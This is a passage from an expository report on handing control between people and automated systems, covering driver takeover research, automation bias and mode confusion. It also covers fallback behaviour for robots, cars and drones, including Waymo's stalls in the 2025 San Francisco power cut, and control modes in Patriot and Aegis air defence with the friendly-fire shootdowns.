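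| What researchers measured | Time after the takeover |
| --- | --- |
| Steering and speed settle on a city road | 8–10 s |
| The driver says "stable" (averages from three studies) | 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 s |
| Position in the lane settles at 70 miles an hour | 35–40 s |
| About a quarter of drivers still spend over 10 seconds a minute out of lane | More than 5 minutes |

The second and fourth rows come from studies that Gruden and colleagues review. The times vary so much partly because the measures differ. A driver can hold a sensible speed while still wandering in her lane, and her own report of being stable depends on her confidence. But all these durations are several times longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. A control system that treats the driver as fully competent as soon as she touches the wheel will therefore overestimate her ability for at least several seconds.

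### Takeovers on real roads

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in ordinary traffic. The cars had level 2 systems, so the drivers were supposed to be watching the road. Reviewers used the videos to exclude takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206.

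The takeovers seldom followed the pattern of the simulator experiments, in which the driver responds to a request. When drivers braked or steered during a takeover, they began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases, usually after seeing something they didn't like.

Wang and Zhou measured the danger by time to collision, the distance to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres a second gives three seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

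The danger therefore often peaks after the person has formally taken control. The drivers took over because the gap was closing, and a car needs time to slow down whoever is braking, so the timing does not show that the drivers caused the danger or that the machine would have done better. Many of the recordings came from volunteers who had fitted their cars with openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system, and who may know more about such systems than most drivers.

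### How much warning to give

If drivers need several seconds to respond and more to recover, the obvious remedy is to ask them earlier. The time budgets that researchers recommend range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues divide the budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left to deal with the problem after the driver's first deliberate input. In the studies compared, the recommended budgets allowed an average of 6.00 seconds for the buffer, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so most of the warning time comes after the driver responds. To give the full 8.65 seconds at 120 kilometres an hour, the car has to recognise the problem almost 290 metres ahead. It can do that for a motorway exit on its map, but not for a ladder that has just fallen off a lorry.

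Warning a driver too early may also cause trouble, because she may see no problem yet, take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore expect results to improve and then worsen as the warning time increases. They describe this curve only qualitatively, and its peak probably varies between people. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, while another study found 10 seconds acceptable.

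Liang and colleagues recommend adapting the time budget to the driver, based on a prediction of how long she will need. The best-tested predictors are where she is looking and whether her hands are free. But no prediction will identify every slow driver, so the car still needs a fallback if she doesn't respond, such as a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which it brings itself to a safe stop.

### Automation bias

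A takeover can also fail because the person never thinks one is necessary. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a machine's wrong advice.

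Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, produced both kinds of error in an experiment. Students flew a simulated aircraft and watched a set of gauges, which were always right. Half also had a computer that alerted them to events and recommended responses, and they knew it was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it on the same events. When the computer gave wrong advice, most followed it even though the gauges contradicted it.

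The students had stopped checking the gauges as carefully, although the computer had not hidden anything or made the gauges harder to read. They were not trained pilots, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found the same kinds of errors among airline pilots a year earlier.

People may also rely on a machine to make up for their own inattention. In *Adaptive automation*, 31 people steered a simulated car at 70 kilometres an hour while doing a second task beside the wheel. In one condition, the automation took over the steering whenever they had looked away for more than 1.5 seconds. They looked away from the road more when they had this backup. There was no other traffic, so looking away carried little risk, and the result is better evidence of reliance on the machine than of misplaced trust in it.

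Knowing a system well does not reliably stop people from relying on it too much. Kahn and colleagues quote Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested Autopilot in 2016 and missed his exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". US regulators later found at least 13 crashes involving deaths in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. Kahn and colleagues also trace the problem to organisations. They contrast Patriot missile crews, whose training favoured trusting the machine, with Aegis crews, whose training favoured human judgement.

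### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person does what would be correct in one mode of a machine while the machine is in another. The pilots of Asiana flight 214 made this kind of mistake with their automatic throttle.

Sarter and Woods (1994), in *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II*, tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator of an aircraft they already flew. One test was to abandon a take-off at low speed while the automatic throttle was controlling the engines. The pilot must disconnect the automatic throttle, because otherwise it can push the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Most of the pilots did not handle this correctly. They were experienced and could operate the automation well in normal flight, but had gaps in their knowledge of what it would do in unusual situations.

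Displays can make such errors more likely. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case. The crew may have meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but entered the same digits in a different mode, which set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. At a typical approach speed, an angle of 3.3 degrees means losing roughly 850 feet a minute, about a quarter of that rate.

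A machine can make its mode easier to notice by showing it through something the operator is already holding. The robot in *Affective Shared Autonomy* copies the movements of a pair of control arms. When the software takes over one of the robot's arms, the matching control arm moves too, so the operator feels the change in her hand.

### What helps, and by how much

Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiments to estimate how much various factors change the average takeover time.

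| Comparison | Change in takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s shorter |
| The second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s shorter |
| A request the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s shorter |
| A visual task with both hands free | 0.29 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
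| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |

The figures for sound and vibration, anticipation and closed eyes each rest on five or fewer studies. But many of these effects are large compared with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Holding a device probably matters so much more than looking at one because the driver has to put it down before she can steer.

The gain from practice was measured in people who took over twice in the same experiment. A driver who has to take over only once a year may lose most of that gain before the next time, which is the situation Bainbridge described. Pilots and plant operators can practise handling failures in simulators, but most drivers get no training for them.

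Gruden and colleagues cite work by Gold and others in which some displays led drivers to react faster but drive worse. They also cite evidence that adding a recommended steering direction to the takeover request shortened reactions, reduced mental workload and made takeovers safer. Such advice could encourage automation bias, however, if the direction is sometimes wrong.

The evidence for intermediate levels of autonomy is mixed. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested thirty people on a simulated control task. They varied which parts of the task the computer did and made it fail from time to time. In normal operation, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered worse from its failures if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Letting the computer choose among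 options improved their awareness and reduced their workload, but barely improved performance. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

An intermediate level of automation can help, but the benefit in the experiments came from keeping the person active. A level 2 car is also an intermediate level, and it leaves the driver little to do except watch, which people do badly. Some researchers consider this more dangerous than either manual driving or fuller automation.

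### How many robots one person can supervise

A person who supervises several robots has to take over repeatedly, each time from a different robot. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) compares this with the signal delays of space operations. When an operator turns from robot A to robot B, robot A has to operate without her input, much as it would if her commands were delayed.

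Goodrich and colleagues drew a curve of how well a robot performs as its operator neglects it for longer. A teleoperated robot's performance starts high and drops almost at once. A fully autonomous robot's performance stays level but lower, since it can do fewer things. Their autonomous robot could only wander and make a map. A robot that follows a list of waypoints does well until it reaches the last one. They argued that a good design should let the robot go as long as possible before its performance drops.

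Olsen and Goodrich later turned this idea into an estimate of how many robots one person can serve:

N = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to get it working acceptably again. If NT is 60 seconds and IT is 20 seconds, the operator can serve three other robots while the first works alone, for a total of four.

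With four robots, she finishes with the last one after 80 seconds, just as the first needs her again. She is always busy and no robot waits, as long as they need help in strict rotation. If they all need help at once, the second waits 20 seconds, the third 40 and the fourth 60.

Even when the robots call independently, they sometimes call close together. Suppose the neglect and interaction times still average 60 and 20 seconds but vary randomly, following the exponential distributions standard in queueing theory. The operator helps one robot at a time.

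| Robots | Average wait for help | Robots working unaided, on average | Operator busy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 s | 1.4 | 47% |
| 3 | 12 s | 2.0 | 65% |
| 4 | 21 s | 2.4 | 79% |
| 5 | 32 s | 2.7 | 89% |

If four robots needed help in perfect rotation, three would always be working while the operator helped the fourth. When they call for help at random times, an average of only 2.4 are working, and each robot waits about as long for help as the help itself takes. The operator is still idle 21% of the time, because calls sometimes overlap and at other times none come. Adding a fifth robot raises the average number working by only 0.3 and makes all of them wait longer.

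The estimate also depends on what the interaction time includes. The operator has to work out where a robot is and what it was doing before she can help it, just as the driver has to make sense of the road. If that adds 10 seconds to each interaction, the formula gives three robots instead of four. Goodrich and colleagues planned to have robots that needed attention send the operator their sensor readings, so she could understand their situation faster.

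Calls that share a cause are the hardest to handle. Fog, a fault in a shared map or a lost radio link can stop every robot in a group at once, and companies that help driverless cars remotely face the same problem. The number of robots an operator can safely supervise then depends on how long each can safely wait, rather than how long it usually works alone. If each robot can wait for a time D and needs an interaction time IT, the operator can reach them all in time only if there are no more than D/IT + 1 robots, rounded down. With a limit of 30 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, she can supervise two robots, half the number that the usual formula gives. If they can wait only 10 seconds, she can supervise one.

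## What the machine does when nobody answers

A machine has some fallback behavior when nobody takes control, whether or not anyone designed that behavior. For example, the pumps in NASA's water-recovery plant kept running when the network failed, so engineers added a timer to prevent this.

Designers have four basic options. Each depends on something about the world that the machine may not be able to check.

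| Fallback | Example | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | A rover halts in the sand | The place is safe, for the machine and for others, until help comes |
| Hold | An aircraft flies in circles | It has enough fuel and room to continue, and its surroundings don't change much |
| Return | A drone flies back to where it took off | It knows where it is, the way back is clear, and it can still land there |
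| Carry on alone | A rover finishes the day's drive | Its last instructions still suit the situation, and it can follow them without help |

Many machines combine these responses. An aircraft may circle for ten minutes and then return. The office assistant in Electric Elves waited for its user but acted alone when the time limit ran out. Whether stopping is the most cautious option depends on where the machine stops.

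### A spacecraft that waits for Earth

Uncrewed spacecraft have traditionally followed a list of timed commands, such as turning a thruster on at one moment and off 2.3 seconds later. The list works only if conditions match what the engineers predicted. If they don't, as Freed and colleagues explain, the spacecraft has to abandon the list and enter safe mode, in which it stays nearly inactive until it receives a new list from Earth.

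A spacecraft typically enters safe mode when a sensor reading goes outside its limits, or when no command has arrived from Earth for longer than a set time. The software cancels the remaining commands and turns off the science instruments and other nonessential equipment. It then finds the Sun with simple light sensors and turns the solar panels towards it to keep the batteries charged. It sends a signal at a low data rate through a wide-beam antenna, which doesn't need precise aiming, and waits. Engineers on Earth work out what went wrong and restart normal operations one step at a time.

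The wait can be long because Mars rovers can communicate with Earth only a few times a day. Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill, in *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation*, describe the rovers' ability to enter safe mode and restart by themselves as significant autonomy. Freed and colleagues treat safe mode as a limitation of software that cannot adapt its plan. Both descriptions are fair, since the software decides when to stop but leaves most of what happens next to people.

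Safe mode suits a probe between planets, which can coast for weeks without steering, in constant sunlight and with nothing nearby to hit. During a braking burn, as in the simulated arrival at Saturn, entering safe mode would send the probe past its destination. Sunlight is less dependable on the surface of Mars. In June 2018, a dust storm cut off the rover *Opportunity*'s solar power, and its team never regained contact.

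### A car whose driver does not respond

When a car driving itself on a motorway gets no answer, its fallback has to begin within seconds. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves within a lane at up to 130 kilometres an hour. It allows this only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

Suppose such a car is travelling at its top speed and detects roadworks while the driver watches a film on the car's screen. It issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request that the driver take over.

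| Time after the demand starts | What the car does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both, and stops the film. It keeps driving but may slow down |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the warning, which must now include one the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre by turning on the hazard lights and braking, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
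| About 19 s | Comes to a stop, if it began braking at 10 seconds from full speed and braked at that limit |

In those 19 seconds the car covers about 520 metres. The car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching an event it knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit. It must issue the demand for an unexpected event as soon as it detects it. If a collision is imminent, a separate rule requires the car to brake as hard as necessary without waiting for the driver. The car may begin the minimal-risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure.

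Under the regulation, the driver can still take over while the car is stopping. But taking hold of the wheel is enough only if the car also confirms that she is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road. She can also override the car by steering firmly, or by braking with a hand on the wheel.

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time, but the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's test took so long that this car could have stopped before they took over. That driver was under no time pressure, though, and might have responded faster to a stronger warning.

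The car also has to check that the driver is likely to respond before it needs a response. It must have detected at least two kinds of sign, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. If a driver fainted, each of these stages took its full time, and the car began braking ten seconds into the demand, it would stop a little over a minute after the driver fainted. It would have travelled about two kilometres in that time.

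The regulation requires the car to stop wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or the lane the car is already in. Any car allowed to exceed 60 kilometres an hour must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, but it should do so only if that reduces the risk. Once the car has stopped, its hazard lights stay on and it cannot drive away without manual input.

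These times appear to be current. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, summarises four later supplements without mentioning any change to them. In June 2026, UN News (2026) described broader rules for automated driving systems, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under those rules from the older regulation. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a car whose user does not respond must then reach a "mitigated risk condition". That name better suits a car stopped in a motorway lane, where the risk is lower than if it had kept driving blindly but may still be considerable.

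### An aircraft that loses its link

A fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback is to follow a route. Procedures vary, but a large civil aircraft in American airspace might behave as follows.

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is inspecting a pipeline when the radio link to its pilot drops. The software waits briefly in case the link returns, then sets the aircraft's radar transponder to 7400, the code that air traffic controllers recognise as a lost link. The aircraft climbs to clear the terrain and improve its chance of regaining the link, then follows a programmed route to a holding point, where it circles for a set time. If the link is still down, it flies to a chosen airfield and lands automatically, or comes down in an area that the crew picked because few people would be at risk.

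Controllers cannot give the aircraft instructions, so they have to move other traffic out of its way, and to do that they need to know its route beforehand. An aircraft that switched to a better route on its own could therefore be more dangerous than one that followed a mediocre route everybody expected.

Fuel limits how long the aircraft can circle. If it has enough for 90 minutes, needs 40 to reach the airfield and must land with 20 in reserve, it can hold for at most 30 minutes. The route can also go out of date during the flight, for instance if a storm moves across it. Similarly, a small drone programmed to return to its launch point will fly to open water if it took off from a boat that has since moved. Designers of armed drones also have to decide whether an attack should continue if the link is lost.

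### Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis there. When one of its cars needs help deciding how to proceed, it sends a question to remote staff, who give advice without taking control of the car (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

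Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the requests built up faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions, adding to the congestion.

If 20 cars sent questions to one person at the same moment, and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait ten minutes and only three would get answers in under two minutes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The signal typically took 150 to 250 milliseconds one way, so any long wait was for a person to answer.

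Waymo told the state regulator that its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area during the peak of the outage. In more than 96% of these, the car then drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve it in the rest. The regulator counts only stops in which a car could not proceed without outside help. This suggests that a brief answer was usually enough, but it doesn't show that the cars could have managed without one.

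The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be a count of stops rather than cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, that just over 800 Waymo cars had entered the outage zone, which would mean about two long stops per car.

According to the SFCTA, at least three of the stalled cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times to report blocked roads, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

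Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. At a city hearing in March 2026, its staff said they had not cancelled trips immediately because their protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. They also said the power company had been too optimistic in estimating when electricity would return. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist, called the episode an apparent "operational management failure".

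That seems fair, but the rule in the software also contributed. Requesting confirmation at a dark traffic light is sensible for one car, and Waymo says the practice had worked during smaller outages. It became a hazard when hundreds of cars had the same reason to request it. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the disruption came from the queue rather than existing congestion.

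Waymo has since changed the rule. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company can now inform its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars can cross at dark traffic lights without contacting remote staff. Waymo also told the city that it had given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

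In effect, Waymo changed its cars to carry on alone in this situation instead of stopping. This should shorten the queue, but it depends more on the car reading each junction correctly. During the outage, police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treats such a junction as an ordinary four-way stop could drive out when an officer wants it to wait.

### When there is nowhere safe to wait

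All these fallbacks work best if there is a safe state, a condition that the machine can reach by itself and remain in without serious harm to anyone until help arrives. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on how long help takes. A car that pauses at a junction for ten seconds is hardly noticeable, but if it is still there half an hour later and blocking an ambulance, it is dangerous, even if its passengers are safe.

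A robot waiting in a safe state can also lose power. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio district, and ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some lost power and needed towing. Later that month, the mayor asked California for new standards on how driverless cars should operate during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

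An operator can reduce the problem by acting before the machines need help. In November 2026, Waymo took some cars off the road ahead of a storm and then paused the service. Even so, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists one car that blocked a flooded junction.

An aircraft that loses its link on final approach has no safe state within reach, because it is too low to circle and has already returned to its landing site. At a height of 60 metres, on the usual three-degree descent and at 40 metres a second, it will touch down in about 29 seconds. If its software waits ten seconds to see whether the link comes back, it uses up about a third of that time.

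An uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link on final approach can only land or climb away. Landing is dangerous if a vehicle has driven onto the runway, and the pilot who might have seen it can no longer intervene. Climbing away requires a working engine and enough fuel, and may take the aircraft into the path of other traffic. If the aircraft climbs away safely, it can go to its holding point, but it will still have to land without its pilot if the link stays down.

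Controllers can make landing much safer by keeping the runway clear from the start of the approach until the aircraft has stopped. The aircraft can then continue its approach and land. This fallback depends on everyone near the runway knowing the plan and keeping to it.

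## Control modes in air and missile defence

Since the 1980s, air-defence crews have been able to change how many decisions their weapons make automatically. These weapons detect aircraft and missiles by radar, identify which are threats, and shoot at them. A ship may have less than a minute to respond to an incoming missile, whereas a rover stuck in sand can wait for its operator.

### The modes of Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

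Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. Aegis does a similar job aboard US Navy warships. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles.

Patriot and Aegis keep a record, called a track, of each object their radar detects. Before anyone fires, the object must be identified. An operator can do this from the object's position, speed, radio emissions and reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, or the software can do it alone. Kahn and colleagues describe how Aegis divides this work into three functions, which the crew can turn on separately: one sends the IFF queries, one assigns an identity, and one removes tracks that look like clutter, such as bad weather, from the display.

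Firing has its own settings. The main public descriptions of them are by Kahn and colleagues, Hawley (2017, *Patriot Wars*), and Bode and Watts (2021, *Meaning-less Human Control*).

| Mode | What the machine may do | How a person stops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Identify and rank threats, but fire only if an operator authorises it | Withhold approval |
| Patriot, automatic | Fire at any track that meets its criteria | Halt the engagement, or abort the missile in flight |
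| Aegis, "Auto SM" | Identify threats and notify the crew to engage them | Not engage |
| Aegis, "Auto-Special" | Fire at any threat that meets set criteria | Halt the engagement |
| Phalanx, automatic | Detect incoming weapons and fire at them within set limits | Override it |

If the operator does nothing, Patriot does not fire in semi-automatic mode but does fire in automatic mode. Switching to automatic mode moves the system from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale and gives the operator only seconds to veto an engagement.

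People choose the mode on all three systems, so the systems are adaptable rather than adaptive. The operator of a Patriot battery sets the mode, but the Army's guidance determines which mode is normal. When Patriot entered service in 1984, crews had instructions not to use the automatic mode. By 2002, official guidance had made it the default.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. An engineer at the manufacturer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorised Safeguard to start, its computer ran most of the battle without human input. That was reasonable in a nuclear war, but Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are much easier to confuse. Its automatic mode was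 also close to all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence the software.

Public accounts of Phalanx are briefer and not entirely consistent. Bode and Watts quote British military doctrine that describes the gun destroying incoming rockets automatically within "very limited parameters". They also quote a 2014 House of Lords answer stating that a person must authorise the release of weapons even with Phalanx. Both can be true if switching the gun to automatic counts as authorisation. Authorising each target separately would be difficult, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres to the ship in five seconds.

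### A Dutch design that changes the level by itself

When a warship's displays show dozens of tracks, choosing modes by hand adds work for a crew that may already have too much. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, describes a Dutch design in which the software would change the mode.

The operator and the software both assess every track, all the time, and the system stores the two assessments separately. There are four levels of autonomy:

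| Level | What the software does |
| --- | --- |
| Advice | Shows its assessment if the operator asks for it |
| Consent | Compares the two assessments and signals any important difference |
| Veto | Acts on its own assessment and alerts the operator, who can intervene |
| System | Takes over the task entirely |

The level of automation can differ between tasks and between tracks. For example, the software might identify distant airliners by itself while the operator deals with a suspicious boat.

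One trigger is the operator's workload. To estimate it, the software counts the tracks, giving extra weight to unknown, suspect and hostile ones because they take more thought. It also measures how quickly the operator responds to its signals and how many differences between the two assessments remain. De Greef and Arciszewski combine these measures because important events are too rare, and reaction times too variable, for either to be reliable alone. As the workload falls, the software returns tracks to the operator, because people with too little to do lose attention.

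This trigger can give the software more tracks when the software is wrong, which matters for weapons. It treats a growing number of differences between the operator and the software as evidence that the operator is falling behind, but the number also grows when the software is making errors and the operator is right.

The other trigger is a backup for a single object that the operator has not dealt with. When the object crosses a set range, the software takes over that task, regardless of the operator's workload. For example, it may take over when a hostile missile comes within a certain distance and nobody has engaged it.

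Suppose radar detects a missile 24 kilometres away, flying towards a ship at 300 metres a second. The ship has to hit it at least 3 kilometres out, and its own missile needs 10 seconds to get there. The ship must fire by the time the incoming missile is 6 kilometres away, so the crew has 60 seconds. If the missile flew at 900 metres a second, the ship would have to fire by the time it was 12 kilometres away, and the crew would have about 13 seconds. Firing at a single fixed range would be too late for the fast missile or needlessly early for the slow one.

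In the notation of Electric Elves, the safety net is H(60)A, which means that the person has 60 seconds to decide before the software does. A version of this rule in Friday, the project's software assistant, cancelled meetings that people wanted to hold. De Greef and Arciszewski say that an operator who has not acted may be distracted, but may also be putting off a decision with serious consequences. A range trigger responds the same way whether the officer has missed a missile or doubts that the object is one.

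### What the Dutch experiments tested

In the first experiment, 18 university students defended a simulated ship. They had to classify and identify every aircraft and vessel within 38 nautical miles and shoot at any that dived towards the ship. The easiest scenario had 9 tracks (1 hostile), the middle one had 19 (7 hostile), and the hardest had 34 (16 hostile).

Every 100 seconds the students rated their workload from 1 to 5, and the ratings rose significantly from each scenario to the next. This supports using the number of tracks as a measure of workload. But the number of hostile tracks rose with the total, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

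The second experiment used a more realistic workstation and eight members of the Royal Netherlands Navy, four warfare officers and their four assistants. It was originally designed to compare the adaptive system with one that never changed level. De Greef and Arciszewski report that people clearly performed better with the adaptive system, while their workload ratings and trust stayed about the same. But the detailed analysis covers only the runs in which the level never changed.

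In those runs, the smuggling scenarios contained more ambiguous tracks than the conventional warfare scenarios. The officers and assistants took longer to identify tracks and left more of them waiting, but did not rate their workload higher. They had apparently kept it comfortable by attending to a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of missing something further out. One said his rating should have been a five for much of the time, because he had not finished the work.

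A trigger based on how busy people felt would therefore have missed the problem, which is a good reason to measure performance as well. The warfare officers also left more signals unanswered than their assistants. De Greef and Arciszewski attribute this to training, as officers normally concentrate on the dangerous cases and leave the easy ones to an assistant. A trigger set for assistants might register an officer's normal way of working as overload.

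The two experiments did not test the safety net, so they do not show how often it would fire at the wrong object or whether an officer would notice the mistake in time to veto the shot.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its crew made the decision to fire.

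Bode and Watts explain why the crew were expecting an attack. In May 1987, the captain of the frigate USS *Stark* watched an Iraqi jet approach and decided not to engage it. The jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then gave captains more freedom to shoot first. On the day of the shootdown, *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used.

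The airliner appeared on radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. The crew had taken it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, but Aegis correctly showed it climbing. They also took its failure to answer their warnings as a sign of hostility, although its pilots were probably not listening to the channels the crew was using.

The mistake about altitude may have come from how the system numbered its tracks. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then automatically changed this to 4131 to match the number another ship was using. The number 4474 passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for the altitude of 4474 after the change would have received that of an aircraft that really was descending. The captain did not know about the change, and the officer who could have checked the altitude did not.

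Sources differ on how much Aegis got right. Kahn and colleagues write that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Bode and Watts report that, according to the Pentagon investigation, the system could not determine an aircraft's type and people had to do so. In both accounts, the altitude data were correct.

A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, lacked Aegis but received the same radar data over a link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter, and his specialists recognised its civilian transponder code at almost the moment *Vincennes* fired. So a crew could read the data correctly in the time available. But *Sides* was not fighting gunboats, so the comparison doesn't show that a better crew on *Vincennes* would have done the same. The Pentagon found that stress had probably contributed significantly to the mistake. A seven-year research programme followed and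 led to changes in the Aegis displays.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. These two shootdowns made up 18% of the system's 11 engagements in the campaign.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, in late March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew sent an IFF query, received no reply and launched. The rules allowed this as self-defence. A 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision.

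The British inquiry listed several contributing factors, including the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, the crew's training and the firing doctrine. It also listed problems with the IFF procedures and possibly with the Tornado's own IFF equipment, and the battery's operation apart from other units. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an engagement against a track that the software had misidentified. Approval gave little protection in such cases because the operator relied on the software's classification.

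The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy missile site and destroyed it.

Commanders wanted a further check before any more launches, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, Patriot displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first launcher to become ready fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it activated its seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

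This was mode confusion involving several people. The order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, but the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. He also doubted that they knew they had hit an F/A-18.

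In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and machine failures behind the incidents. It criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software as badly suited to the mission.

Misclassification is especially dangerous when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software recognises every missile but misidentifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. During a campaign with 40,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles, 4 of the 14 missiles it reported would be friendly aircraft. An operator who had heard that the software was 99.99% accurate would probably not expect more than a quarter of its alarms to be false.

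### Friendly fire since 2024

In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18. A Navy investigation found that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the shootdown, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025).

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, early in the American war with Iran. All six aircrew ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It gave no cause for the mistake and said an investigation was under way.

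Nothing in that statement suggests that automation was involved. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who suspected that a piloted Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, but CENTCOM declined to comment. If the sources were right, the losses reveal little about the control modes of ground-based systems.

### Why Patriot crews became poor monitors

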